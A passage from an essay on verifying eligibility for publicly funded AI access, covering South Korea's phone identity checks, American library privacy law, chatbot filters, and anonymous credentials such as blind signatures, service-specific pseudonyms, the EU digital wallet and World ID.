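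The government originally planned to rely more on face scans. It added the alternatives after the privacy regulator and the National Human Rights Commission asked for changes, according to Park Soo-hyung (2026), in *대포폰·명의도용 뿌리뽑는다...'안면인증' 7월부터 도입*. A customer who chooses the scan gets three attempts. If all three fail, the shop can confirm the customer's identity another way and record how it did so.

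That fallback matters because the scan did not work well in shops. Shortly before the launch, *현장 이용률 1%인데"…휴대폰 안면인증 의무화 앞두고 유통현장은 걱정* (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026) reported an in-person recognition rate of only 30% to 40%. If each attempt independently succeeds 35% of the time, 27% of honest customers will fail all three. The real share could be higher, because someone whose face has changed since the ID photo may fail every time. The ministry says it improved recognition during the trial.

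Customers have mostly avoided the scan. On the first day, a seller in Seoul told Seo that only one of 31 customers had used it. This suggests that, given a choice, many people prefer to prove their identity without giving a company a scan of their face. The new rule's effect on crime will therefore depend largely on how hard the alternatives are to fake. The ministry planned to have shops automatically check residence records for forgery, starting in September.

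Stronger identity checks do not stop people from letting others use accounts opened in their names. In South Korea, lenders persuade people with bad credit to take out phone contracts and hand over the phones for cash. A face scan does not catch this, because the person in the shop is the real customer. The ministry plans to make phone companies warn customers that the practice is illegal, and to restrict people who take out contracts for several expensive phones within a short time. It also wanted contracts to block further sign-ups in the customer's name by default from November. An AI programme with verified accounts could copy this default, so that a thief with stolen documents could not open a second account in the victim's name.

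### A check for a discount and a check for every use

Lifeline and SIM registration both check people when they sign up, but with very different consequences. The table compares them with South Korea's new rule.

| Check | What it establishes | What someone loses by failing it |
|---|---|---|
| Lifeline | Low income, and no existing discount | The discount |
| Mexico's 2026 register | Who is responsible for each line | The line, except for emergency calls and alerts |
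| South Korea's phone contracts | That the buyer is the person on the ID card | The new contract, until another method succeeds |

People could still make calls if Lifeline's database were deleted. A SIM register, by contrast, links a name to everything people later do with the line, which can include using services that did not exist when the government created the register. SK Telecom's part of AI for All will let people phone a chatbot, so the face scan at the phone shop may indirectly identify someone who asks about a divorce, even if the chatbot does not require a name.

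A government that only wants to stop people from claiming access twice should therefore keep proof of eligibility separate from records of use. If it also wants to keep banned users out, it needs some lasting link between the two. It could limit that link to a list of banned people and leave everyone else's conversations unconnected to their names.

### How libraries protect reading records

American public libraries usually ask for a name and address before they lend a book, so they can recover it if it isn't returned. People can read in the building without giving a name, and many libraries offer visitors a guest pass for the computers. Once a borrower has returned a book, the library no longer needs to know who had it.

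Librarians began to defend this privacy more formally after 1970, when federal tax agents asked libraries in Milwaukee and elsewhere who had borrowed books on explosives. The agents were looking for bombers, but most people who read about explosives are students, miners or novelists. The American Library Association advised libraries to keep borrowing records confidential unless the authorities obtained a proper legal order.

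States then turned this advice into law. Florida passed the first such statute in 1978. Today 48 states and the District of Columbia have one, while Hawaii and Kentucky rely on opinions from their attorneys general. The protection varies by state. New York's law lets a library release records with the reader's consent, for the library's own operations, or in response to a subpoena, a court order or another statute. Requiring a subpoena protects readers less than requiring a court order, because a prosecutor or lawyer can often issue a subpoena without persuading a judge.

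The FBI's Library Awareness Program tested these protections during the Cold War. Agents visited scientific libraries, mainly in New York, and asked staff to report readers who might be working for the Soviet Union. The programme became public in 1987, after agents approached a clerk at Columbia University and a librarian refused to cooperate. The FBI argued that Soviet agents were collecting unclassified research and recruiting students and librarians. Its concern had some basis, since documents that are harmless individually can together reveal a secret, just as forty innocent questions to a chatbot can reveal a planned break-in. But the FBI was asking librarians to judge readers by their nationality and interests. It later searched its files for information on more than 200 people in connection with criticism of the programme.

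### Section 215 and the value of deleting records

After the September 2001 attacks, section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask a secret court for "any tangible things", including library records, relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. A library that received such an order could not tell the patron. Some libraries responded by shredding their computer sign-up sheets every day. In 2003 the Justice Department announced that it had not yet used section 215, so librarians may have overestimated the immediate danger.

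They were right about how broadly the law could be interpreted, although its largest use involved telephones. Edward Snowden's leaks revealed in 2013 that the government was using section 215 to collect most Americans' call records in bulk, including numbers and times but not conversations. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorise this, and Congress ended the bulk programme. Section 215 expired in March 2020, except for investigations that had already begun.

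A court had approved the collection of the call records, but it met in secret and issued orders that each covered millions of people. Requiring a court order therefore protects users much better if each order must name a person or account and give specific grounds for suspicion. The government may also have powers to demand records without a judge's approval. In 2005 the FBI used one such power, a national security letter, to demand records of computer use from a group of Connecticut libraries. Four librarians challenged the demand, and the FBI eventually withdrew it.

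Deleted records cannot be handed over in response to any kind of demand, or stolen by hackers. If use stays constant, an AI operator that keeps conversations for 30 days holds about one twenty-fourth as many at any time as one that keeps them for two years. But unlike a library, an AI operator needs some history to detect slow attacks. A reasonable compromise would be to delete ordinary conversations after a few weeks, keep flagged ones longer, and require a court order to disclose either except in an emergency. Under this policy, someone who spread an attack over several months would sometimes escape detection.

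### Filters that adults can ask to lift

Libraries also restrict some material, partly because the universal service fund pays for their internet discounts on the condition that they follow the filtering rule in *United States v. American Library Association*. The rule covers obscene images, child pornography, and, when children use the computers, material harmful to minors. The trial court found that filters mistakenly blocked many thousands of harmless pages.

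The Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the law by six votes to three. The government's lawyer had told the justices that adults who wanted the filter off would not have to explain why. Justice Kennedy, who voted to uphold the law, added that an adult might have a valid complaint if a particular library could not lift the filter promptly.

Asking a library to turn off its internet filter can be embarrassing, and some libraries refuse. In 2010 Washington's supreme court held that the state's constitution allowed a library district to keep its filter on for adults, because libraries may choose what to include in their collections.

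A public chatbot could let adults lift its filters on many subjects without giving a reason. A nurse could turn off warnings about overdoses, and a novelist could turn off limits on violent scenes. This would spare them many false alarms. Letting users lift the filter on nerve agents would be reckless, because one person could harm thousands of others. The chatbot would need a short list of subjects on which nobody could lift the filter, and a longer list on which any adult could.

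Libraries have occasionally removed an item for everyone. In October 2001 the US government asked the libraries that keep its publications to destroy a CD-ROM with data on public water supplies because it feared terrorists would use it. Researchers lost a useful source, but no librarian had to decide which readers looked suspicious. Refusals that apply to every user of an AI model work the same way. Their fairness is a good reason to prefer them to checks on individuals when few honest people need the answer.

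### Where a chatbot differs from a book

Libraries don't need to know much about their readers, partly because a book gives a reader limited help. Someone who borrows a chemistry textbook still has to find the right chapter, understand it and work out why an experiment failed. A chatbot can help with all of this and adapt its advice to the equipment the user has at home. If it writes code, the result may be a working tool. An agent can also use that tool, for example to break into a network without further help from the user.

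Library rules therefore suit a chatbot best when it only answers questions and adds little to what books and downloadable models already offer. An agent needs rules closer to those for telephones or banks. Its operator could log outward actions, such as websites contacted and messages sent, and keep that log longer than the conversations that led to them. The operator would then have a lasting record of a pupil's agent sending 5,000 emails, but not of a pupil asking how phishing works.

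Code does not fall clearly into either category. An attacker can ask for a program, copy it and run it at home, where the operator cannot log what it does. The operator would have to refuse or filter such requests, or check conversations for suspicious patterns before deleting them.

### Libraries that offer AI

American libraries have begun to add AI to their services. In July 2026, a library system in Utah introduced an AI programme called BrAIny at all five of its branches, according to the Standard-Examiner's *Weber County Library System rolls out BrAIny AI program at all branches* (2026). The University at Albany's *UAlbany Study Examines Public Library AI Programs* (2026) suggests that libraries can help communities learn to evaluate AI and take part in decisions about its use. The theologian Matthew Gaudet goes further in *A.I. should be free at public libraries* (2026), arguing that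 free public access would be fair compensation because AI companies have profited from the work of millions of writers who never consented.

Libraries have not yet agreed on rules for generative AI. *A Comparative Analysis of Public Library Generative AI Policies* (Evjy, 2026) examined policies from 16 library systems and found that most favour "responsible innovation" but differ widely in how much risk they accept. *AI Policy for Public Libraries* (Park, 2026), published in October, presents a survey of public library workers that will inform a model policy.

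A library that offers a commercial chatbot may lose control of its readers' privacy. If readers log in with their own accounts, the AI company learns who they are and keeps their conversations, and a state law written for libraries may not apply to the company. The library could use one shared account, but the company could not tell readers apart and might punish all of them for one person's misuse. The Utah system logged 161,000 one-hour computer sessions in a year. If one session in 20,000 led the company to close the shared account, the system would lose its chatbot about eight times a year.

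Giving each session a temporary number would solve much of this problem. The company could link one reader's requests for an hour and end the session if the requests looked dangerous, but it could not link them to the same reader's visit the following week. The library could also host a small open-weight model, such as the smaller version of Apertus, and keep no conversations. Readers would get weaker answers, but they could already run the same model at home.

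Short sessions would hinder long attacks by agents even more than the daily time limit suggested for unverified users. If a library computer erased everything after an hour, an agent would have to start again each session unless the user saved its work on a memory stick.

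## Proving eligibility without giving a name

A government that promises every resident one AI allowance has to check that each claimant lives in the country and has not already claimed. A library can skip these checks and give each computer session a throwaway number because it serves whoever walks in. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to check both facts without learning the claimant's name, although the obvious way is to ask for it, as Malta's government login does.

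### Four things a check can establish

An ordinary identity check does four things at once. It shows whether someone belongs to the eligible group, such as the residents of a country (eligibility), whether they have claimed access before (uniqueness), and who they are (identity). It also allows their conduct to affect their later access, for instance through a ban (accountability).

A service can have the first three without the fourth. Election officials in India, for example, mark each voter's finger with ink that lasts for weeks. The mark shows that the person has voted without revealing their name.

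The digital equivalent goes back to the American cryptographer David Chaum. According to Privacy Guides' *Privacy Pass* (2025), he published papers on the subject in 1982 and 1985, and in the second he complained about how much data companies and government agencies were collecting. His main tool was the blind signature, which lets an office sign something it cannot see. Chaum compared it to signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper, so that the signature goes through to the slip inside.

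### A blind signature with small numbers

Suppose a residence office publishes two numbers, 33 and 3, and keeps a third, 7, secret. To sign a number, the office raises it to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it and dividing by 33. The remainder should be the number the office signed.

1. A resident chooses 4 as a token number and 2 as a secret blinding factor. Her phone cubes the 2, multiplies the result by 4 and sends the office 32.
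2. The office checks her name, residence and earlier claims, ticks her off the list and signs 32. In this case the signature is also 32, because 32 to the 7th power leaves 32 when divided by 33.
3. Her phone divides the signature by the blinding factor and gets 16.
4. She later shows the chatbot's operator the token 4 and the signature 16. The operator calculates that 16³ is 4,096, which leaves 4 when divided by 33, so the signature is genuine. It records that somebody has spent token 4.

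Raising a number to the secret exponent 7 reverses raising it to the public exponent 3. Signing therefore turns the cubed blinding factor back into 2, which the phone can then divide out.

The operator saw 4 and 16 without her name, and the office that knew her name never saw either number. Comparing their lists would not link her name to those numbers, because a resident with token 17 and blinding factor 4 would also have sent the office 32. In Malta, by contrast, comparing two lists of activation codes might connect a person to a ChatGPT account.

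Anyone can factor 33 into 3 times 11 and use that to work out the secret number, so real systems use a number with more than 600 digits. They also scramble the token with a one-way function before signing it, because otherwise someone could forge a token by picking any signature and cubing it. Since the office cannot see what it signs, it gives each key a single meaning, such as "one resident's allowance for January 2027".

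Timing can still reveal who used a token. If one resident collects a token at three in the morning and somebody uses a token two minutes later, the two are probably the same person. Phones can avoid this by collecting tokens well before their owners use them.

### How a ban can last

Unlinkable tokens also protect people who misuse the model. If the office issues a new token every month, someone banned in January can come back in February without the operator recognising them. A separate token for every question would be even more private, but the operator could no longer tell that forty questions about a hospital's network came from one user.

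The fix is a pseudonym that stays the same for one person at one service. The resident's phone holds a secret number that the office has certified without seeing, and each service has its own public number. The phone raises the service's number to the power of the secret, divides by a fixed prime and uses the remainder as the pseudonym. Suppose the prime is 23, the chatbot's number is 2 and a library's is 3. A resident whose secret is 6 will always have the pseudonym 18 at the chatbot and 16 at the library. A resident whose secret is 9 will have the pseudonym 6 at the chatbot. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can work backwards from a pseudonym to the secret.

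The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here it shows that the pseudonym comes from a secret the office has certified, so users cannot invent their own pseudonyms.

The operator can now ban number 18, and the user will still be number 18 after getting a new email address, phone number and internet connection. The user can also appeal without giving a name, by proving that the pseudonym is theirs. The table compares this with the alternatives.

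| What the user shows | Eligible | Second claim blocked | How long a ban lasts | Operator learns the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not checked | No | Until the next visit | No |
| A blind-signed token each month | Yes | Yes | Until the next token | No |
| A service-specific pseudonym | Yes | Yes | As long as the secret stays the same | No |
| A national identity login, passed on to the operator | Yes | Yes | Indefinitely | Yes |

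How widely a ban applies depends on what counts as one service. The three operators of South Korea's AI for All could enforce each other's bans if they used the same number for each user, but they could then also combine what they know about that user.

Lost phones are a harder problem. If a replacement phone gets a new secret, banned users will report their phones lost to regain access. If the office instead keeps copies of the secrets, it can calculate everybody's pseudonyms. Allowing one replacement a year seems a tolerable compromise, although it lets a banned user return once a year.

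A permanent pseudonym also offers limited privacy, because over several years a person may tell a chatbot their job, their street and their daughter's name under the same pseudonym. In 2007, cryptographers proposed a way to avoid this, called "blacklistable anonymous credentials". The user takes a new pseudonym each time and proves that none of their earlier ones is on the ban list, without revealing which ones were theirs. An operator that deletes ordinary conversations after 30 days would lose little by letting pseudonyms change every month, because it could not link conversations it had already deleted.

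### Rate limits and revocation

Pseudonyms make usage limits simple, since the operator can hold number 18 to thirty answers a day as easily as a named customer. The operator can also limit use without pseudonyms. IETF's *ACT* (2025), a draft technical standard for "anonymous credit tokens", describes tokens that hold a balance, intended for uses such as prepaid API access. A user with 1,000 credits could spend 30 and get back a new token worth 970, which the issuer cannot link to the old one. With each payment, the user reveals a one-time number, called the nullifier, so that no one can spend the same token twice.

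A related technique reveals a user's secret number if they exceed the limit, which in this example is one request per period. In each period, the phone draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret, say 7, and every request reveals one point on the line. The first request might reveal that the line has height 13 at position 2. Countless lines pass through that point, so a user who stays within the limit keeps the secret hidden. A second request in the same period might reveal height 22 at position 5. The operator can then work out that the line rises by 3 per step and crosses the axis at 7, and can block that secret.

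The office also needs a way to cancel credentials when people emigrate, die or lose their phones. The easiest way is to have all credentials expire every month and stop renewing them in these cases. But the office could then quietly cut off a critic by refusing to renew. A guarantee would need to require written reasons for a refusal, as European law does when a bank turns down a basic account.

### What the operator gives up

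An anonymous credential proves only what its issuer has checked. A proof of residence, like Malta's login, involves no background check. The credential could also certify other facts, such as a job at a hospital, but not a person's purpose, because no issuer knows what someone intends to do. These credentials therefore cannot replace the checks on employer and intended use that AI companies make before relaxing safeguards on hacking.

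Pseudonyms also make it harder for police to identify a dangerous user. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a pseudonym would have made it as hard for the killer to open a second ChatGPT account as a passport check would. But if OpenAI had reported the first account, it would have had no verified name to give the police. It could still have passed on the conversations and an internet address. Police can often identify a person from these, but it takes longer.

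A government could soften this by keeping each user's name in encrypted form and splitting the key between, say, a court and the privacy regulator, so that both would have to agree before anyone could read a name. Privacy would then depend on those two institutions as well as on the encryption, and the American call-records case shows that a court's approval is not always much protection. Whether that added risk is justified depends on what the model can do, and it probably isn't justified for a chatbot that adds little to what people can find in a library.

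### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known recent proposal of this kind. Its authors include researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities. A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person. The design requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that nobody be able to trace its use, even if the issuer and the services work together.

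The proposal relies on AI being unable to appear in person or break modern cryptography. The paper is mainly about fake social media accounts and bots, but it also mentions people who make multiple claims for free computing credits, which is almost exactly the problem a universal compute entitlement would face.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single one can shut a person out of the internet. This weakens bans, because a user banned from a chatbot that accepted credentials from five issuers could return up to four times. A programme for residents would more naturally have one issuer, the state, which is the concentration of power that Adler and colleagues warn about. The programme might do better to let people choose among several issuers that share a register of who already has a credential.

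The paper makes an argument and does not report a trial. It cites an estimate that the underground trade in registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022. That range is so wide that it is hard to estimate how much revenue the trade would lose to a credential.

### The European Union's wallet

The largest public project that could supply such proofs is the EU's digital identity wallet, a phone app that will hold documents such as identity cards, driving licences and education records. EU countries were supposed to offer one by 24 December 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that 24 of the 27 would miss the deadline. On 2 December a Latvian official said practically no country would meet it, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The European Commission was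 still working on the certification requirements.

The wallet will let people show one fact, such as their age, without revealing the rest of the document. Under the 2024 law behind it, services must also accept pseudonyms unless another law requires identification, and the technical design must not let anyone track what people do with their wallets.

The technology may not live up to this. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) asks whether the EU can build an untraceable identity at all. An ordinary digital signature works like a serial number, so if someone shows two websites the same signed proof of age, the websites can match the signatures. The wallet's designers planned to prevent this with batches of single-use proofs, each with its own signature. Websites cannot match these, but the issuer created all the signatures and could still recognise them in a website's records. In June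 2024 a group of well-known cryptographers told the Commission that this was not good enough and recommended anonymous credentials derived from Chaum's work.

For an AI programme, the single-use proofs would be a large improvement on a named login, as long as the state never sees the operator's records. They would not protect a user if the state demanded those records.

The wallet is optional, and a programme that accepted only the wallet would exclude people who have no smartphone or cannot get the underlying documents. A post office or library could give those people a printed one-time code after checking a paper document or after a social worker vouched for them.

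### World ID

World, which Sam Altman co-founded, issues IDs without relying on a state. Its Orb, a ball-shaped camera, photographs a person's irises and turns the images into a code, which the company compares with those of everybody already enrolled. The person then gets a World ID and can use it without giving a name.

In October 2026, World opened its identity app to users in more than 150 countries (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*). The app handles three kinds of proof, but people still have to visit an Orb to prove that they are human. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World is also offering its tools to banks and wants AI agents to be able to show that a verified person is behind them. Downloads are a poor measure of adoption. In spring 2025, almost two years after its launch,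 World put the number of people verified by an Orb at about 12 million, or one in every 670 people on Earth.

Checking each newcomer for duplicates among everyone enrolled also becomes more error-prone as a system grows. If one comparison in a billion wrongly matched two people, a newcomer would have a 1% chance of a false match with 10 million people enrolled, and nearly 10% with 100 million. World chose irises because they vary much more from person to person than faces do. A residence office avoids the problem because it can look up a name in a register.

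Regulators have objected mainly to how World collects its data. Spain ordered it to stop in March 2024, and in May 2025 Kenya's High Court told it to delete the biometric data it had gathered there. In January 2025 Brazil barred it from paying people for their scans, reasoning that someone who needs the money cannot freely consent. A similar worry applies to a government that makes AI access depend on an iris scan, especially if people need the service to apply for benefits. People who later regret being scanned also cannot change their irises as they could a password.

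### Forged documents

Cryptography protects a credential only after someone has issued it. If the issuing office accepts a forged identity card, the forger gets a genuine credential. If a forged card costs $2 to make and 1% of them pass the check, each credential costs the forger an average of $200, the same amount that made replacing accounts expensive in the earlier calculation. If 20% pass, the cost drops to $10.

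AI makes forgery easier, which has led South Korea to reconsider part of its mobile identity system. Since July 2022, residents have been able to show their identity card details on a phone. In June 2026, the interior ministry said it would review this service and might abolish it because people were using AI to forge identity documents, according to Lee Dong-jun (2026) in *AI 위조에 뚫린 스마트폰 신분증…행안부, 도입 4년 만에 전면 폐지 검토*. The review covers the identity check in PASS, the phone companies' app, which has about 13.8 million users.

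The size of the problem is unknown. Yoon Hong-jip (2026) found in *'1380만 이용' PASS 폐지 검토한 행안부…위·변조 현황은 파악 안해* that the ministry has kept no count of forgeries or their causes and has only passed suspicious online posts to the police. The ministry expects the results of a study around the end of the year and says it has not made a decision.

The phone companies blame the people who check the cards. Shops can scan a QR code in PASS to confirm that a card is real, but busy staff often just look at the screen, which may be showing an edited screenshot. Hong Ji-hu reported this argument for ZDNet Korea in September, along with the companies' warning that the government's own app would have the same weakness if nobody scanned it. The companies have an interest in keeping PASS, but their point seems right. If so, the forgers copied the look of a credential without obtaining one. That would not work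 on an AI operator, because its computers would check the signature every time.

South Korea has tightened the rules for sign-up. Han Jeong-ho (2026), in *카카오페이·토스서도 주민등록증 진위확인…23일부터 시행*, reported that the payment apps Kakao Pay and Toss would start checking resident cards, including the photograph, against government records on 23 November. This stops people from using invented identities or swapped photographs. It may not stop someone who has a stolen card and an AI-made video of its owner's face.

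Stronger enrolment is more work for honest users. People can register for PASS by photographing the card they already have, whereas the chip-based version of the government's app requires a new card, and perhaps a fee and a visit to a local office. A universal programme could accept the photograph for a small usage allowance and ask for the chip only from people who want to run agents for hours.

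Anonymity makes mistakes at enrolment harder to undo. If the office discovers that it gave blind-signed tokens to 500 forgers, it cannot tell the operator which tokens to cancel. The damage can last until the tokens expire, which takes up to a month with monthly expiry or up to a year if tokens are valid for a year.

The uniqueness check helps uncover stolen identities, because a real owner who applies later will learn that someone has already claimed in their name. But this makes the identities of people who never apply the safest to steal. The office could write to every resident when someone claims in their name, which would cost little more than the postage.

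### Lent and sold credentials

No one needs to forge a credential if real people will lend theirs. In May 2023, two months before World's official launch, TechCrunch reported that sellers in China were offering verified World IDs from other countries for as little as $30. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then hand the account to a bot. They recommend limiting how much each credential can be used and requiring the original holder to renew it regularly.

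Tying the credential to a device also makes lending it harder. The South Korean government issues each mobile identity card to one smartphone, registered in the holder's own name, as Han Jeong-ho reported in August. Anyone lending their credential would have to hand over that phone or approve every login. Many people own an old phone they could lend, but fewer have a second one with a contract in their name.

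Lasting bans restrict credential lending more than account closures do, because anyone caught lending cannot lend again. The owner of the script in the South Korean example could run it by borrowing 288 credentials at $5 a month each, for only $1,440 a month. But if monitoring caught half of the lenders each month, the owner would have to find 144 new ones every month. Finding willing residents would soon be a bigger obstacle than paying them, at least for a small operation. A criminal network with professional recruiters could probably keep going for years in a large country.

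Some lenders might not understand what they were doing, such as a pensioner whose grandson borrowed the phone. A permanent ban for a first incident would be harsh, so the operator could instead suspend the pseudonym for a month and explain why.

### AI services that accept anonymous tokens

A few companies already use this kind of cryptography for AI. Since 2024, Apple has attached a single-use token based on blind signatures to requests that iPhones send to Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run its larger models. The token shows that a request is valid without tying it to a user, and an outside company relays the request to hide the phone's internet address. The browser maker Brave gives paying users of its Leo assistant tokens that prove they have subscribed but not which subscriber they are.

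These tokens prove that someone has a right to use a service, but not that the person is a resident who has claimed only once. They also give the operator no lasting pseudonym to ban. Apple's design also rules out looking for patterns over time, since the company says it keeps nothing after sending the answer.

Other services that advertise access without an account often use weaker substitutes. AntSeed's *LLM APIs Without an Account*, a blog post by a company that sells such access, looked at ten options and found that most replaced the sign-up with a limit on each internet address, a browser fingerprint or a cryptocurrency wallet. A limit on each address can block legitimate users who share one, such as people in a library, and an attacker can get around it by renting thousands of addresses.

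*ZK API Usage Credits*, by Crapis and Buterin, proposes that a user deposit money once and then use it to pay for AI requests that the provider cannot link to each other or to a name. In the discussion below the post, omarespejel, a former engineer at Hugging Face, objected that the provider still sees how long each answer is and how quickly the model starts to reply. With enough requests, software could use these details to group them by user.

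The text of the requests may reveal even more. People paste in their own letters, and a distinctive writing style can identify an author who never mentions a name. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) examines whether removing the account is enough to hide a user's identity. An operator therefore should not promise users anonymity just because it does not ask who they are. It can make the narrower promise that it holds no list of names, which an auditor can check.

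Malta may soon have a chance to try this. Its first free subscriptions run out in May 2027, around the time the European wallet is due. If the government renews the programme, residents could log in as they do now, collect a blind-signed token instead of an ordinary activation code, and redeem it with OpenAI or Microsoft. The government would still pay for only one subscription per person, but it could no longer link accounts to people, even with the companies' help. The companies would first have to agree to accept the tokens, and a government is best placed to demand this while negotiating the price.
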